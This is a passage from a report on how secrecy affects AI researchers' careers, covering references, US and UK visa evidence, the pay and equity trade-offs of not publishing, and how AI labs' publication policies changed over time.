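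A referee who cannot describe an applicant's unpublished result can offer only general praise, which the committee has to take on trust. Committees are more likely to trust a referee they have heard of, so a system that relied more on letters would probably favour people who already work with famous researchers. Selection already favours well-placed applicants. *Forecasting Success of Computer Science Professors and Students* (2023) found that the ranking of a student's previous university was a significant factor in admission to prestigious North American programmes. A published paper lets someone from an obscure university demonstrate their ability to strangers.

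Private review would give a committee better evidence than a letter. A university could ask two or three outside experts to sign a confidentiality agreement, read the unpublished manuscript and report on its quality and originality without revealing the method. This would be manageable for a tenure case, which has one candidate and takes months, but much harder for 300 job applicants. Each reader also increases the chance of a leak, and some employers would refuse to let outsiders see the work.

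Both methods work better for a delay than for permanent secrecy. Friedman and Schneider suggest that interim reviews of junior staff should accept signs of progress before publication, such as working prototypes or papers under revision. A department could likewise accept a finished paper that its author is holding for six months, and check later that it came out.

An employer can reward a researcher for a result that stays secret permanently, but she cannot show that result to her next employer. So she loses much of the credit for it when she leaves, unless former colleagues can vouch for her.

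## Publication records in immigration rules

Researchers who work outside their own country may also have to prove their ability to a government. This affects many AI researchers in the United States, because they were born abroad and need permission to stay. Papers help with all four American immigration routes that suit accomplished researchers, though none strictly requires a publication.

| Route | What it offers | What the applicant must show |
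|---|---|---|
| EB-1A, extraordinary ability | Permanent residence (a green card) | A major award, or three of ten kinds of evidence |
| EB-1B, outstanding professor or researcher | Permanent residence | Two of six kinds of evidence, and a suitable job |
| O-1A, extraordinary ability | Temporary work visa | A major award, or three of eight kinds of evidence |
| National interest waiver | Permanent residence without a job offer | A three-part test of the planned work and the person |

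### Which evidence depends on publishing

U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides these petitions, explains its approach in its Policy Manual. USCIS's *Chapter 2* (2025) lists ten kinds of evidence for EB-1A, two of which concern the arts. The other eight are awards, membership of selective associations, published material about the applicant, judging other people's work, original contributions of major significance, scholarly articles, a leading or critical role at a distinguished organisation, and high pay. USCIS's *Chapter 4* (2025) lists almost the same eight for O-1A.

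Scholarly articles are among the easiest kinds of evidence to provide. Papers at recognised conferences count, and O-1A applicants need not be the first author or show that anyone has cited the paper. USCIS accepts that a single item may satisfy a category, so an applicant's first paper matters far more at this stage than the tenth. A preprint alone is less certain to count, because USCIS describes scholarly articles as generally peer reviewed.

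Published work can help with two other categories. High citation counts support a claim of a major contribution, although USCIS warns that publication alone does not establish one. Reviewing papers counts as judging if the applicant can prove the reviews were completed, and conferences tend to recruit reviewers from published researchers. A researcher with a good public record can therefore meet the requirements of three categories without an award, press coverage or a high salary.

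Someone whose work is entirely confidential can most easily show high pay, using a contract or pay statement, and a critical role, using a detailed letter from the employer. USCIS gives a research position at a distinguished company as an example of evidence of a critical role for O-1A, while for EB-1A it refers to a senior research position.

Researchers whose work is unpublished can still show original contributions, though this is harder. USCIS accepts evidence of commercial use and expert letters that describe the contribution and its significance. Letters to USCIS are not published, so a lab could explain that a secret method had halved the cost of running a popular product without telling competitors how it worked.

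These alternatives suit commercial secrecy better than withholding for safety. A company researcher who keeps a profitable method secret may have a high salary, an important role and proof that the method is in use. A university researcher who withholds a dangerous method may have neither the salary nor the role, and cannot document commercial use because nobody is using the method.

USCIS also accepts comparable evidence when a category does not readily apply to someone's occupation. For example, it suggests that a person in industry could offer a presentation at a major trade show in place of published articles. But having no articles is not enough to qualify for this option. Many AI researchers in companies do publish, so an officer could decide that the category applies to their occupation. A trade show presentation is also public, so it would not help someone whose results must stay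 secret.

The EB-1B categories give researchers who do confidential work fewer ways to qualify. They cover prizes, selective memberships, other people's publications about the applicant's work, judging, original research contributions and authorship, but not pay or a critical role. An immigration lawyer on Cyrus Mehta's blog quotes the authorship rule as covering scholarly books or articles in journals with international circulation. Northwestern University's *Outstanding Professor or Researcher* adds that applicants need at least three years of research or teaching experience. A private employer must have at least three full-time researchers and documented accomplishments in the field, so a lab's earlier papers could help its staff qualify even after it stops publishing.

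The national interest waiver is more flexible. Applicants need an advanced degree or exceptional ability. Under the administrative decision *Matter of Dhanasar*, they must also show that their planned work has substantial merit and national importance, that they are well placed to advance it, and that the country would benefit from waiving the usual job offer requirement. USCIS's *Advanced Degree or Exceptional Ability* (2025) treats a PhD related to an important emerging technology as an especially positive factor, though a degree is not enough by itself. Applicants can show a record of success through papers or other evidence, including letters from interested government agencies. A researcher whose confidential work matters to national security might obtain such a letter.

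### How officers judge the whole record

Meeting the minimum number of categories does not guarantee approval. In *Kazarian v. USCIS* (2010), a federal appeals court criticised the agency for questioning the importance of an applicant's evidence while still counting categories. USCIS responded by adopting a two-step review for EB-1A. Officers first count the categories, then decide in a "final merits determination" whether the person is among the small percentage at the top of the field. They make a similar overall assessment for O-1A and EB-1B.

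Publications count for more in this second step. For EB-1A and O-1A, USCIS tells officers that papers in highly ranked journals can carry particular prestige, and its EB-1A guidance explicitly includes conference proceedings. High citation rates, unsolicited invitations to speak at conferences and experience at leading institutions also help.

Reference letters carry less weight when nothing else supports them. USCIS says in its EB-1A guidance that they should not be the cornerstone of a case, and it expects an acclaimed person's reputation to extend "well beyond the circle of their personal and professional acquaintances". This is a serious problem for a researcher whose only informed referees are colleagues at the same lab. Still, officers must not reject a petition just because one kind of evidence is missing if the applicant has met enough of the other categories.

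The acclaim must also be sustained. A researcher who published widely during her PhD and then spent five years on confidential projects may have little recent recognition, in which case she would need other evidence that her standing had lasted.

The final merits step is legally disputed. In *Anahita Mukherji vs. Loren K. Miller* (2026), a journalist challenged the denial of her EB-1A petition in a federal court in Nebraska. *Mukherji v. Miller Raises New Questions About The Kazarian-Based EB-1A "Final Merits" Step* (2026), by the law firm Fennemore, explains that USCIS had agreed that she met five categories but still refused her. The court ordered the agency to approve the petition, partly because USCIS had imposed the final merits step without the public consultation that a new rule requires. Fennemore thinks the decision may also help applicants whom USCIS faults for a lack of recent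 acclaim.

USCIS still uses the final merits step. Two months after the Nebraska ruling, Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *Testing The Limits Of USCIS Discretion* (2026) described the step as deeply embedded in practice and as the stage where many otherwise qualifying petitions fail. Applicants with few publications therefore cannot rely on the ruling to protect them.

### Two applicants compared

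Suppose two machine learning researchers apply for EB-1A. Elena works at a university on an ordinary academic salary. She has published eight conference papers, with 1,200 citations in total, and regularly reviews for NeurIPS. Karim leads a project at a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models. He earns far more than most people in his field, but none of his work is public.

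| Evidence | Elena | Karim |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarly articles | Yes | No |
| Judging others' work | Yes, with proof of her reviews | Only if someone invites him to review |
| Major original contributions | Probably, if her citations are high for the field | Possibly, with detailed letters and proof of commercial use |
| Leading or critical role | Uncertain | Probably, with a letter from the lab |
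| High pay | Probably not | Probably |

Elena can probably satisfy three categories with evidence an officer can check independently. Karim can probably satisfy two, and for a third he must persuade the officer that a secret contribution has had a major effect on the field. If he succeeds, he faces the same difficulty in the final merits step. The lab's reputation would help him there, but Elena could compare her citations directly with those of other researchers.

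Withholding one result might barely weaken Elena's immigration case, since she would still have seven papers and her record as a reviewer. But if the withheld paper would have accounted for 700 of her 1,200 citations, her claim to a major contribution would be much weaker. A six-month delay would matter mainly if she had to file soon, because a new paper needs time to attract citations.

Karim could improve his case without revealing his secret work. At the first step of its review, USCIS accepts scholarly articles in suitable publications whatever their quality, so one paper on a harmless topic could give him a third category of evidence. The rules therefore reward having some public record more than publishing any particular result. The pressure to publish is greatest on someone whose only important finding is the one she wants to withhold.

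WeGreened (2026), a law firm's summary of its own successful cases, reports an EB-1A approval for a machine learning professional with no peer-reviewed publications. The case shows that approval is possible without them, but the firm selected only successes, so its summary can't be used to estimate how often similar applicants fail.

### Approval rates and the H-1B changes

USCIS approved 74.7 percent of EB-1A petitions in October–December 2024 but only 32.2 percent in April–June 2026, the lowest quarterly rate on record, according to *USCIS Releases Third Quarter Approval Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (Espinoza Jaen, 2026). Over the same period, the approval rate for national interest waivers fell from 62.7 percent to 35.7 percent in July–September 2025, then recovered to 55.3 percent. The O-1 rate fell only from 94.4 to 91.0 percent, although it covers artists and film workers as well as scientists.

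VisaNation Law Group's *FY 2026 Approval Rates Show Increased Scutiny for EB-1A and EB-2 NIW* reports 1,342 EB-1B approvals and 73 denials in October–December 2025, an approval rate of about 95 percent. The same person would not necessarily find EB-1B twice as easy as EB-1A, because people can file their own petitions for EB-1A and the national interest waiver, while EB-1B and O-1A require an employer or another sponsor, who may screen out weak cases.

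Stricter officers may explain only part of the EB-1A decline. Gettys, in *Melania's 'extraordinary ability' visa now rejecting actual geniuses under Trump*, summarised a *Washington Post* investigation that found no evidence of an order to crack down. Finn Reynolds of Lawfully, an immigration data firm, attributed about half of the increase in denials to tougher scrutiny and half to weak applications, many of them based on templates or written with AI. But the number of approvals also fell, from almost 8,900 to about 5,200 over comparable nine-month periods. More weak petitions would not by themselves reduce the number of approvals, unless they delayed stronger ones.

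These figures do not separate AI researchers from other applicants, or applicants with papers from those without, so they cannot show how much a paper improves anyone's chances. Gettys also reports a lawyer's account that USCIS found a technology entrepreneur met none of the categories, even though the entrepreneur had raised more than $60 million and appeared in 20 news articles. Even extensive commercial evidence is therefore not a dependable substitute for a research record.

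Maurer (2026) reports in *USCIS Tightens Immigration Filing Rules, Raising Risks for Employers* that since 5 August 2026 officers have had more discretion to deny a petition without first requesting further evidence. Applicants therefore also have less chance to fix an incomplete case, which is riskier for someone like Karim, whose evidence needs more explanation than a list of papers would.

The H-1B, the usual temporary visa for skilled workers, requires a qualifying job but no evidence of acclaim, so an applicant's publication record hardly matters. The Trump administration has made this visa more expensive by imposing a $100,000 fee on the entry of new H-1B workers. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) reports that the government has extended the fee through September 2027. The National Foundation for American Policy's *Analysis of USCIS Denial Rates for High Skilled Immigrants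 and Temporary Visas* (2026) reports that a proposed rule would also significantly raise the minimum wages for these workers.

Companies that recruit abroad now have a strong reason to consider O-1A instead of H-1B. O-1A has no annual lottery, and employers can file at any time of year. Mondaq's *The Evolving Landscape Of O-1A Visas And EB-1 Petitions* attributes growing interest in O-1A and EB-1 partly to uncertainty over the H-1B lottery and long green card delays. Researchers who move from H-1B to these routes gain a new reason to publish. The effect is probably weaker for highly paid lab staff, because a December 2025 rule changed the H-1B lottery to favour better-paid jobs.

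### The United Kingdom's Global Talent visa

The UK relies more on expert endorsement. Under Home Office rules in 2025, a researcher with a suitable post at an approved university or research institute, or with a recognised fellowship, could use fast-track endorsement. The rules set no minimum number of papers, but the university or fellowship panel would usually have considered the applicant's publications already. Other scientists could ask a body such as the Royal Society to review their record.

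AI specialists could also apply under digital technology, where Tech Nation assessed whether they were recognised as leaders or potential leaders. They also had to meet two of four further criteria. One was significant technical or commercial contributions as an employee, which someone like Karim might show with detailed evidence from his lab. Another was research that had been either published or endorsed by an expert. These criteria allowed for private work more clearly than EB-1A does, although Karim would still have needed referees who knew his work and were free to describe it.

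### How much the rules affect behaviour

Immigration rules create a legal incentive to publish, but they don't show how many researchers publish because of it. Most applicants also want papers for jobs, and the same paper serves both purposes. Approval data do not include applicants' reasons for publishing or whether they had considered withholding a result.

A survey could ask researchers whether they had ever released a paper, or released it sooner, to support a visa petition. Because people might be reluctant to admit this, a study could also compare how often immigrants post papers before and after they receive green cards, using citizens at the same career stage as a comparison group. If visa petitions encourage publication, immigrants should post less, or wait longer to post, once they have permanent residence, with no similar change among citizens. Job changes could also produce that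 result, because a green card makes it easier to move to a new employer, which may have different rules on publishing.

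## What researchers give up or gain in pay when they do not publish

Companies that restrict publication may have to pay researchers more to attract them. Economists call this extra pay a compensating differential because it offsets an unattractive feature of the job. It is hard to measure because jobs that allow publishing also differ from jobs that don't in their duties, their resources and the people they attract.

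### Job offers to the same scientist

Comparing salaries across companies could hide any pay that scientists give up for the freedom to publish, because companies that allow publishing may hire better scientists, who would earn more anywhere. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by studying biologists who had received several job offers while finishing a postdoc and comparing the salaries each one was offered.

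Suppose two biologists, Ana and Ben, each receive three offers:

| | Jobs that allow publishing | Jobs that forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $100,000 and $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Ben | $70,000 | $80,000 and $80,000 |

Ana and Ben would each earn $10,000 more by giving up publishing, even though the average salary is $90,000 in both columns. The averages are equal because Ana, the stronger candidate, gets most of her offers from companies that allow publishing. Comparing only offers made to the same person removes the difference in ability.

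Stern found that employers who let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered the same biologist less money than employers who did not. The pattern remained when he left out academic jobs, so low university salaries do not explain it. It appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person.

He describes two ways openness could affect pay. The preference effect lowers pay, because scientists enjoy publishing and accept less money for a job that allows it. The productivity effect raises pay. If publishing gives a company the "ticket of admission" to outside research that Gans and colleagues also discuss, the company may share some of the resulting profit with its scientists.

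Job offers show only the net of the two effects. If a biologist would give up $15,000 a year to publish, and taking part in open science makes her worth $5,000 more to the company, a job that lets her publish will pay $10,000 less than one that doesn't. The pay gap between offers can therefore be smaller than the amount scientists would give up.

Part of the discount is probably for the freedom to choose projects rather than for publishing. Stern's science-oriented employers allowed both, but an AI lab could allow one without the other. His method also controls only for differences in ability that all the employers could see. An employer that had worked with Ana before might offer her more than the others for reasons unrelated to its publication policy. Stern studied biologists more than twenty years ago, so the size of the discount may be quite different in machine learning.

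### What pay scientists say they would need

Job offers show what employers think they have to pay, but not the lowest pay each scientist would accept. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Almost no salary increase would persuade some of them to give up publishing, but more than a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give it up for no extra pay.

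In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier account of the research, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. If someone would take $90,000 with publishing and $100,000 without it, that person's price for giving up publishing is $10,000 a year. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

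This spread matters because a company has to compensate only the scientists it needs to hire, not the average scientist. Suppose 300 scientists want industry jobs. A hundred would give up publishing without extra pay, another hundred would want an extra $10,000 a year, and the rest would want at least $40,000. Companies with 80 secret research posts between them could fill those posts without paying extra if they could find applicants from the first group. With 150 posts, they would have to offer $10,000 more to fill the last 50. If everyone received the same salary, the first hundred would also get the extra $10,000, even though they would have given up publishing without it.

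Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker "taste for science" than those who preferred academia, and cared more about salary and access to resources. A company may therefore find plenty of applicants who don't mind secrecy, but it may never hear from the scientists who would mind most.

Sauermann and Roach found that candidates who rated their own ability highly, and those at top-tier universities, wanted more money to give up publishing. These candidates also expected higher pay if they could publish. In an earlier working paper, *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (2011), Sauermann and Roach concluded that able scientists are no cheaper than others for a company that allows publishing, and more expensive for one that restricts it. A company that hires only people who are indifferent to publishing may save money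 but end up with weaker researchers. Self-rated ability partly reflects confidence, but confidence would not as easily explain the same pattern among students at top-tier universities.

These findings are compatible with Stern's, because jobs that allow publishing can pay less on average even if a third of industry-bound scientists would give up publishing for no extra pay. His biologists had also stayed in research after their PhDs, so they may have valued publishing more than PhD candidates heading for industry do. However, the survey answers are limited because candidates can say that no salary would be enough when nobody is offering them one.

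Scientists who valued peer recognition or contributing to society asked for more pay to give up publishing, while those who cared about money asked for less. In the earlier working paper, Sauermann and Roach also found that some scientists published to advance science or to move to better-paid jobs.

What would compensate a scientist for not publishing depends on why she publishes. If she publishes to get a better salary later, a higher salary now may satisfy her. Sauermann and Roach point out that if she accepts low pay to publish, she may demand a raise or leave once her papers have made her more valuable. If she wants recognition, a patent or the respect of colleagues might partly make up for not publishing. A scientist who publishes to contribute to society is harder to compensate with money, but she may be the most willing to withhold a dangerous result, because publishing it would defeat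 her purpose.

The surveys asked about jobs with different publication policies, which affect much more of a researcher's work than holding back one paper does. A scientist who would want an extra $20,000 a year to stop publishing altogether might want nothing extra for withholding one result in ten. But if that result was the best work of her career, she might want nearly as much as for withholding all ten.

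### What AI researchers earn after moving to industry

Researchers who stop publishing disappear from publication records. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked those records to US Census employment records, so it could follow 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021 even if they stopped writing papers. The data include only people who published at least once, which leaves out anyone who joined a secretive company without ever having written a paper.

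An AI researcher in industry had to earn $595,000 a year to be in the top 1 percent by pay in 2001, and $1.94 million in 2021 (both in 2015 dollars). The equivalent in universities rose only from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap between the two grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by 75 percent.

Most researchers earned far less than these amounts. Between 2011 and 2021, men doing AI research in industry earned an average of $158,000, compared with $93,000 for men in universities. For women the averages were $113,000 and $77,000. The university averages include some doctoral students and part-time teachers, so they understate what established professors earn.

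Akcigit and colleagues studied what changes when researchers leave academia by comparing those who moved from a university to industry with those who moved between academic employers. They matched people of the same age and field who changed jobs in the same year, and followed them from three years before the move to three years after. People who stayed in their jobs would be a worse comparison group, because those who change jobs may be unusually ambitious or unhappy, and often get a raise.

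Three years after a permanent move to industry, researchers were publishing about 65 percent fewer papers a year than the comparison group, after adjusting for the gap between the groups before the move. For example, if two researchers each wrote three papers a year before changing jobs, and the one who moved to another university kept writing three, the one who moved to a company would write about one.

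Patents rose by 530 percent, but from a low base, since the chance of getting at least one patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. Earnings were 63 percent higher than those of similar researchers who moved within academia, compared with a 23 percent premium for scientists in all fields.

The 63 percent does not isolate the price of not publishing, because a move to a company also changes a researcher's duties, equipment and colleagues, and usually ends her teaching. She may publish less because she is building a product, even if her employer would approve a paper. She may also have decided to stop publishing before she looked for a new job. Akcigit and colleagues found no sign that the two groups' output was diverging before the moves, but this can't rule out a change of plans at the time of the move.

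Industry here also means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals, banks and manufacturers, and the records do not include companies' publication policies. The moves date from 2004 to 2018, so they are weak evidence about the stricter rules that AI labs introduced later. Still, the fall in papers is similar to the 57 percent drop that Miserocchi and colleagues estimated for researchers who joined large technology companies. Both studies suggest that researchers who move to industry should expect to publish much less, whatever the reason.

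A better test would apply Stern's method to AI labs. Economists could compare the pay that labs with different publication rules offered to the same researchers. They could also check whether a lab's offers rose after it tightened its publication rules, relative to offers from labs whose rules stayed the same. Either comparison would have to include equity, which can be worth far more than a salary.

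### How equity works at frontier labs

Labs commonly grant equity, a stake in the company, in one of two forms. A stock option lets an employee buy a share later at a fixed price, so it becomes valuable if the share price rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once certain conditions are met.

The employee normally has to stay at the company for the grant to vest, meaning it becomes hers. If a grant of 4,000 shares vests evenly over four years, a researcher who leaves after one year keeps 1,000 and loses the rest. She may struggle to sell those shares while the company is private. Some labs therefore arrange tender offers, in which the company or outside investors buy shares from staff at a set price.

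Anthropic arranged a share sale for current and former employees in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, those with at least two years' service could sell up to 20 percent of their shares, for a maximum of $2 million each. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion.

The sums are now much larger. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* describes the registration statement that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 before a planned stock market listing. In an April 2026 tender offer, current and former employees and other shareholders sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for a total of about $4.66 billion. On 30 June, outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them. Holders could already exercise the options that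 made up about $50.1 billion of this, while the other $48.1 billion or so still depended on further conditions.

The average exercise price was $2.89 a share. A researcher with options on 100,000 shares at that price would have made about $2.3 million before tax by exercising them and selling at the April tender price. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives an assumed listing price of $74, at which the same options would be worth about $7.1 million. Early employees may have exercise prices below the average, and recent recruits may have much higher ones.

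Dividing the $98.2 billion by Anthropic's 5,300 employees gives more than $18 million each, but few employees may have close to that much. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its current staff joined later, when shares were more expensive. The total may also include options held by former employees. The filing does not show how much of it belongs to researchers.

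Anthropic also expected to record $23.7 billion in future expenses for restricted stock units, over about 2.1 years on average. This is an accounting estimate of what the company has promised, most of which staff have not yet received.

A listing makes shares easier to sell, though not all at once. IBTimes UK reports that some directors, officers and current and former staff could sell or transfer up to 10 percent of their covered shares from the first day of trading, and another 35 percent after Anthropic published its 2026 results. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported expectations that the company would be worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Some investors had already lowered their estimates from the top of that range to the bottom, which would cut the value of an employee's shares by about a quarter.

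These gains don't measure what Anthropic had to pay people to give up publishing. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts the company's value at $965 billion in May 2026, nearly sixteen times the valuation used in the 2025 buyback. Each share rose by less because Anthropic had issued new ones. But someone who accepted a job in early 2025 could not have known how valuable her equity would become. To estimate a compensating differential, economists would need to know what she and the company thought the equity was worth when she accepted the offer. Staff who never wanted to publish also receive equity, so most of it may be unrelated to secrecy.

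### Whether equity replaces publication credit

Money can replace some of the benefits of a paper. A researcher who published mainly to get a better-paid job has less need to publish once she has one. High pay can also count as evidence in some immigration petitions, as publications can. But pay, including shares, does not help outsiders judge her work or other scientists build on it.

If equity fully replaced publication credit, well-paid researchers would lose interest in publishing even when their employer allowed it. If they still wanted the credit but valued the equity more, they would publish whenever they could, and some would take a pay cut to do so once they had enough money. Observers cannot tell which is true while a researcher is waiting for her shares to vest, because in both cases she stays and does not publish.

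A stock market listing could help to show whether equity outweighs researchers' wish to publish or removes it. Until she can sell her shares, a researcher who leaves for a university may have to give up money that she can't replace. Once she can sell them, she can afford a lower salary. If, soon after they could sell, many researchers moved to jobs with more freedom to publish, this would suggest that equity had outweighed their wish to publish without removing it. If they stayed, they might still have wanted to publish but preferred the lab's computing power or colleagues.

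Some researchers may also never feel rich enough to take a pay cut. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to wealthy technology workers, told Axios that even people with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their luck changed. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* also reports that some researchers expect AI to take over more of their work and reduce their bargaining power. They have a reason to earn as much as possible now, even if they would rather publish.

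Axios also describes other motives, including access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to choose a technical approach, but does not mention publication. This is weak evidence that researchers no longer care about publishing, because the people Axios quotes are a recruiter and a financial adviser, and the article is about moves between labs that may have similar restrictions.

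High pay may also change who applies. Axios, citing an unnamed source, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about recruits who come for the money and not the mission. Sauermann and Roach found that people who care more about money ask for less extra pay to give up publishing, so such recruits could make secrecy cheaper for a lab. But if the lab withheld a result for safety, they might be more likely to accept a competitor's higher offer to come and use it.

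Owning shares gives researchers a direct financial reason to keep their work secret, but usually a small one. Suppose a researcher owns $5 million of shares in a lab worth $965 billion, and publishing her method would reduce the lab's value by 0.1 percent. She would lose $5,000, which she might accept in order to publish an important paper. The lab would lose nearly $1 billion. It therefore can't rely on share ownership to keep her from publishing, and needs rules about what researchers can publish.

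Unvested equity makes those rules far more effective. If the lab could dismiss her for publishing without permission, and half her shares had not vested, she would risk losing $2.5 million as well as her salary. That would discourage her from revealing a method useful to criminals, but also from publishing evidence that the lab's product was unsafe. She would be paid the same whether the lab withheld her work to protect the public or its profits.

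Owning shares doesn't necessarily give staff a say in publication rules. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic employees other than the founders hold a class of stock that lets them vote on only a narrow set of issues. The seven founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A researcher who wants a more open publication policy probably has more influence by threatening to leave than by voting.

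### What a researcher takes with her when she leaves

A researcher who leaves a lab generally keeps her vested shares but may not be able to take her unpublished work. Anthropic included former employees in both its 2025 and its 2026 tender offers, so leaving did not necessarily prevent people from selling their shares. A researcher may put off leaving for a year or two to keep equity that has not yet vested, and the gap in her publication record grows in the meantime.

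The closest evidence on the size of the gap in a researcher's publication record is the 65 percent fall in papers that Akcigit and colleagues found, though a researcher under a strict publication policy might publish nothing at all. They did not study how the missing papers affected people who later looked for other jobs.

Patents could partly make up for missing papers, since they name their inventors and anyone can read them. A researcher could list them on her CV, and Amato and colleagues want university committees to consider them. But a company that wants to keep a training method secret will not patent it, so the researchers with the most secret work may leave the company without papers or patents on that work.

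How much a lack of publications matters depends on where the researcher goes next. Another AI lab may already know her reputation or be able to test her skills directly, while a university would have more trouble judging work it could not read. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70 percent of AI researchers who left academia remained in industry over the next five years, so for most of them the academic record did not become important again within that time.

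Early employees are in the safest position. Someone who joined Anthropic as a well-known professor in 2022 might leave with several million dollars and a long list of earlier papers, and could afford to take a few years to rebuild her public record. Someone who joined straight from a PhD in 2026 and left a year later might have few vested shares and only the papers from her doctorate. The second researcher would have given up as much publication credit per year of secret work, when she needed it more, and received much less equity.

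## What AI labs promised researchers about publishing and what they allow now

Several companies attracted academics by letting them keep publishing, before frontier labs could offer recruits equity worth millions. Facebook founded Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University. FAIR's researchers presented their work at academic conferences and gave away much of their code, including PyTorch, now a standard tool for building machine learning systems. Academics who joined could carry on much as before, with higher pay and more computing power.

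Google Brain, a research group inside Google, made academics a similar offer. It hired established professors such as Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014, attracted people who wanted to do open-ended science. Someone quoted by Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, recalled the early premise that "you'd only be researching, it wouldn't be about making money". In 2022 DeepMind produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers, so new recruits had good reason to expect to publish too.

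Apple, long known for secrecy, followed in December 2016, when Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor who worked for Apple, announced at NeurIPS that the company would start publishing AI papers. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, reported the news in his AI newsletter. Apple could already afford high salaries, so its decision suggests that money alone was not attracting all the researchers it wanted, though it may have had other reasons.

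OpenAI made the clearest written promise. When it launched as a non-profit in December 2015, it said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). It did not guarantee that every paper would be published, but it gave no grounds for withholding one.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, co-wrote that announcement, but three weeks later he described the policy differently in an email to Elon Musk, which the website Internal Tech Emails reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, because an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could use its work to build something unsafe. He called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" "for recruitment purposes", at least in the short term. OpenAI (2024) released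 emails between its founders during a dispute with Musk, and VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* listed this passage first.

The email is rare direct evidence that a lab's leader valued openness as a way to hire people. It records only one founder's view, and his safety argument may have been sincere. But a researcher who joined in 2016 because of the public announcement would not have known that one of the two people who wrote it expected the openness to be temporary.

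### From exceptions for safety to limits for competition

OpenAI soon began to describe exceptions in public. On an early mission page, it promised not to "keep information private for private benefit", but expected eventually to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. By the time of its 2018 charter, OpenAI still published most of its AI research, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this "traditional publishing" and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. Researchers who joined after 2018 therefore had some warning that they might be able to publish less.

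In March 2023, OpenAI published a technical report on its GPT-4 model that left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited safety and competition as its reasons. It had anticipated the safety reason in its charter, but the competitive reason is hard to reconcile with the promise on its mission page, unless OpenAI regarded its commercial success as a public benefit because the revenue funded its mission.

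Google changed its publishing policy at about the same time. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff that the company would publish research only after turning it into products. A few months earlier, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, a hugely popular product that used the transformer, which Google had introduced in a paper. A products-first rule can be worse for a researcher than a six-month embargo, because she cannot predict when she will be allowed to publish. If another team cancels the product, her paper may never come out.

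In April 2023, Google merged Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. The new lab had to do research and also build Gemini, Google's family of large language models. One former DeepMind engineer told Fortune that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google" (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

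In 2025 Meta, formerly Facebook, placed FAIR inside a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. That October it cut about 600 jobs across the division, some of them at FAIR. A reorganisation is weaker evidence of secrecy than a rule restricting publication, because the remaining researchers may still be free to publish. But it can reduce the number of papers by leaving fewer people whose main job is to write them.

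Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, promised researchers less freedom to publish. In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, it said that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable because it does not want to speed up such progress. Recruits who read this knew that they might have to keep such work private and that the company gave safety as its reason.

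OpenAI's history fits the earlier reasoning that a lab with no products loses little by promising openness. Google, Facebook and Apple fit it less well, because they were already making large profits when they let their researchers publish. This is probably because a paper on recognising images or playing board games did little to help anyone compete with Google's advertising or Apple's phones. A paper on training a better chatbot can help competitors improve a kind of product that Google now sells. This would also explain why the strictest known rules concern generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

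### How publication review works and who can block a paper

Before a paper goes to a conference or arXiv, its authors typically send a draft to managers or specialist colleagues for publication review. The reviewers look for trade secrets, inventions the company might patent, security risks and claims that could embarrass it. They can approve the draft, ask the authors to remove details, delay it or refuse permission, and unlike conference reviewers, they may refuse because the paper is too useful.

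The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had made its review stricter. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan says one new rule is a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI.

DeepMind researchers also needed several approvals before publishing, Investing.com reported in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). If every approver has a veto, together they can block many papers even if each rejects only a few. For example, if four people must agree and each independently approves 90 percent of drafts, only about 66 percent get through.

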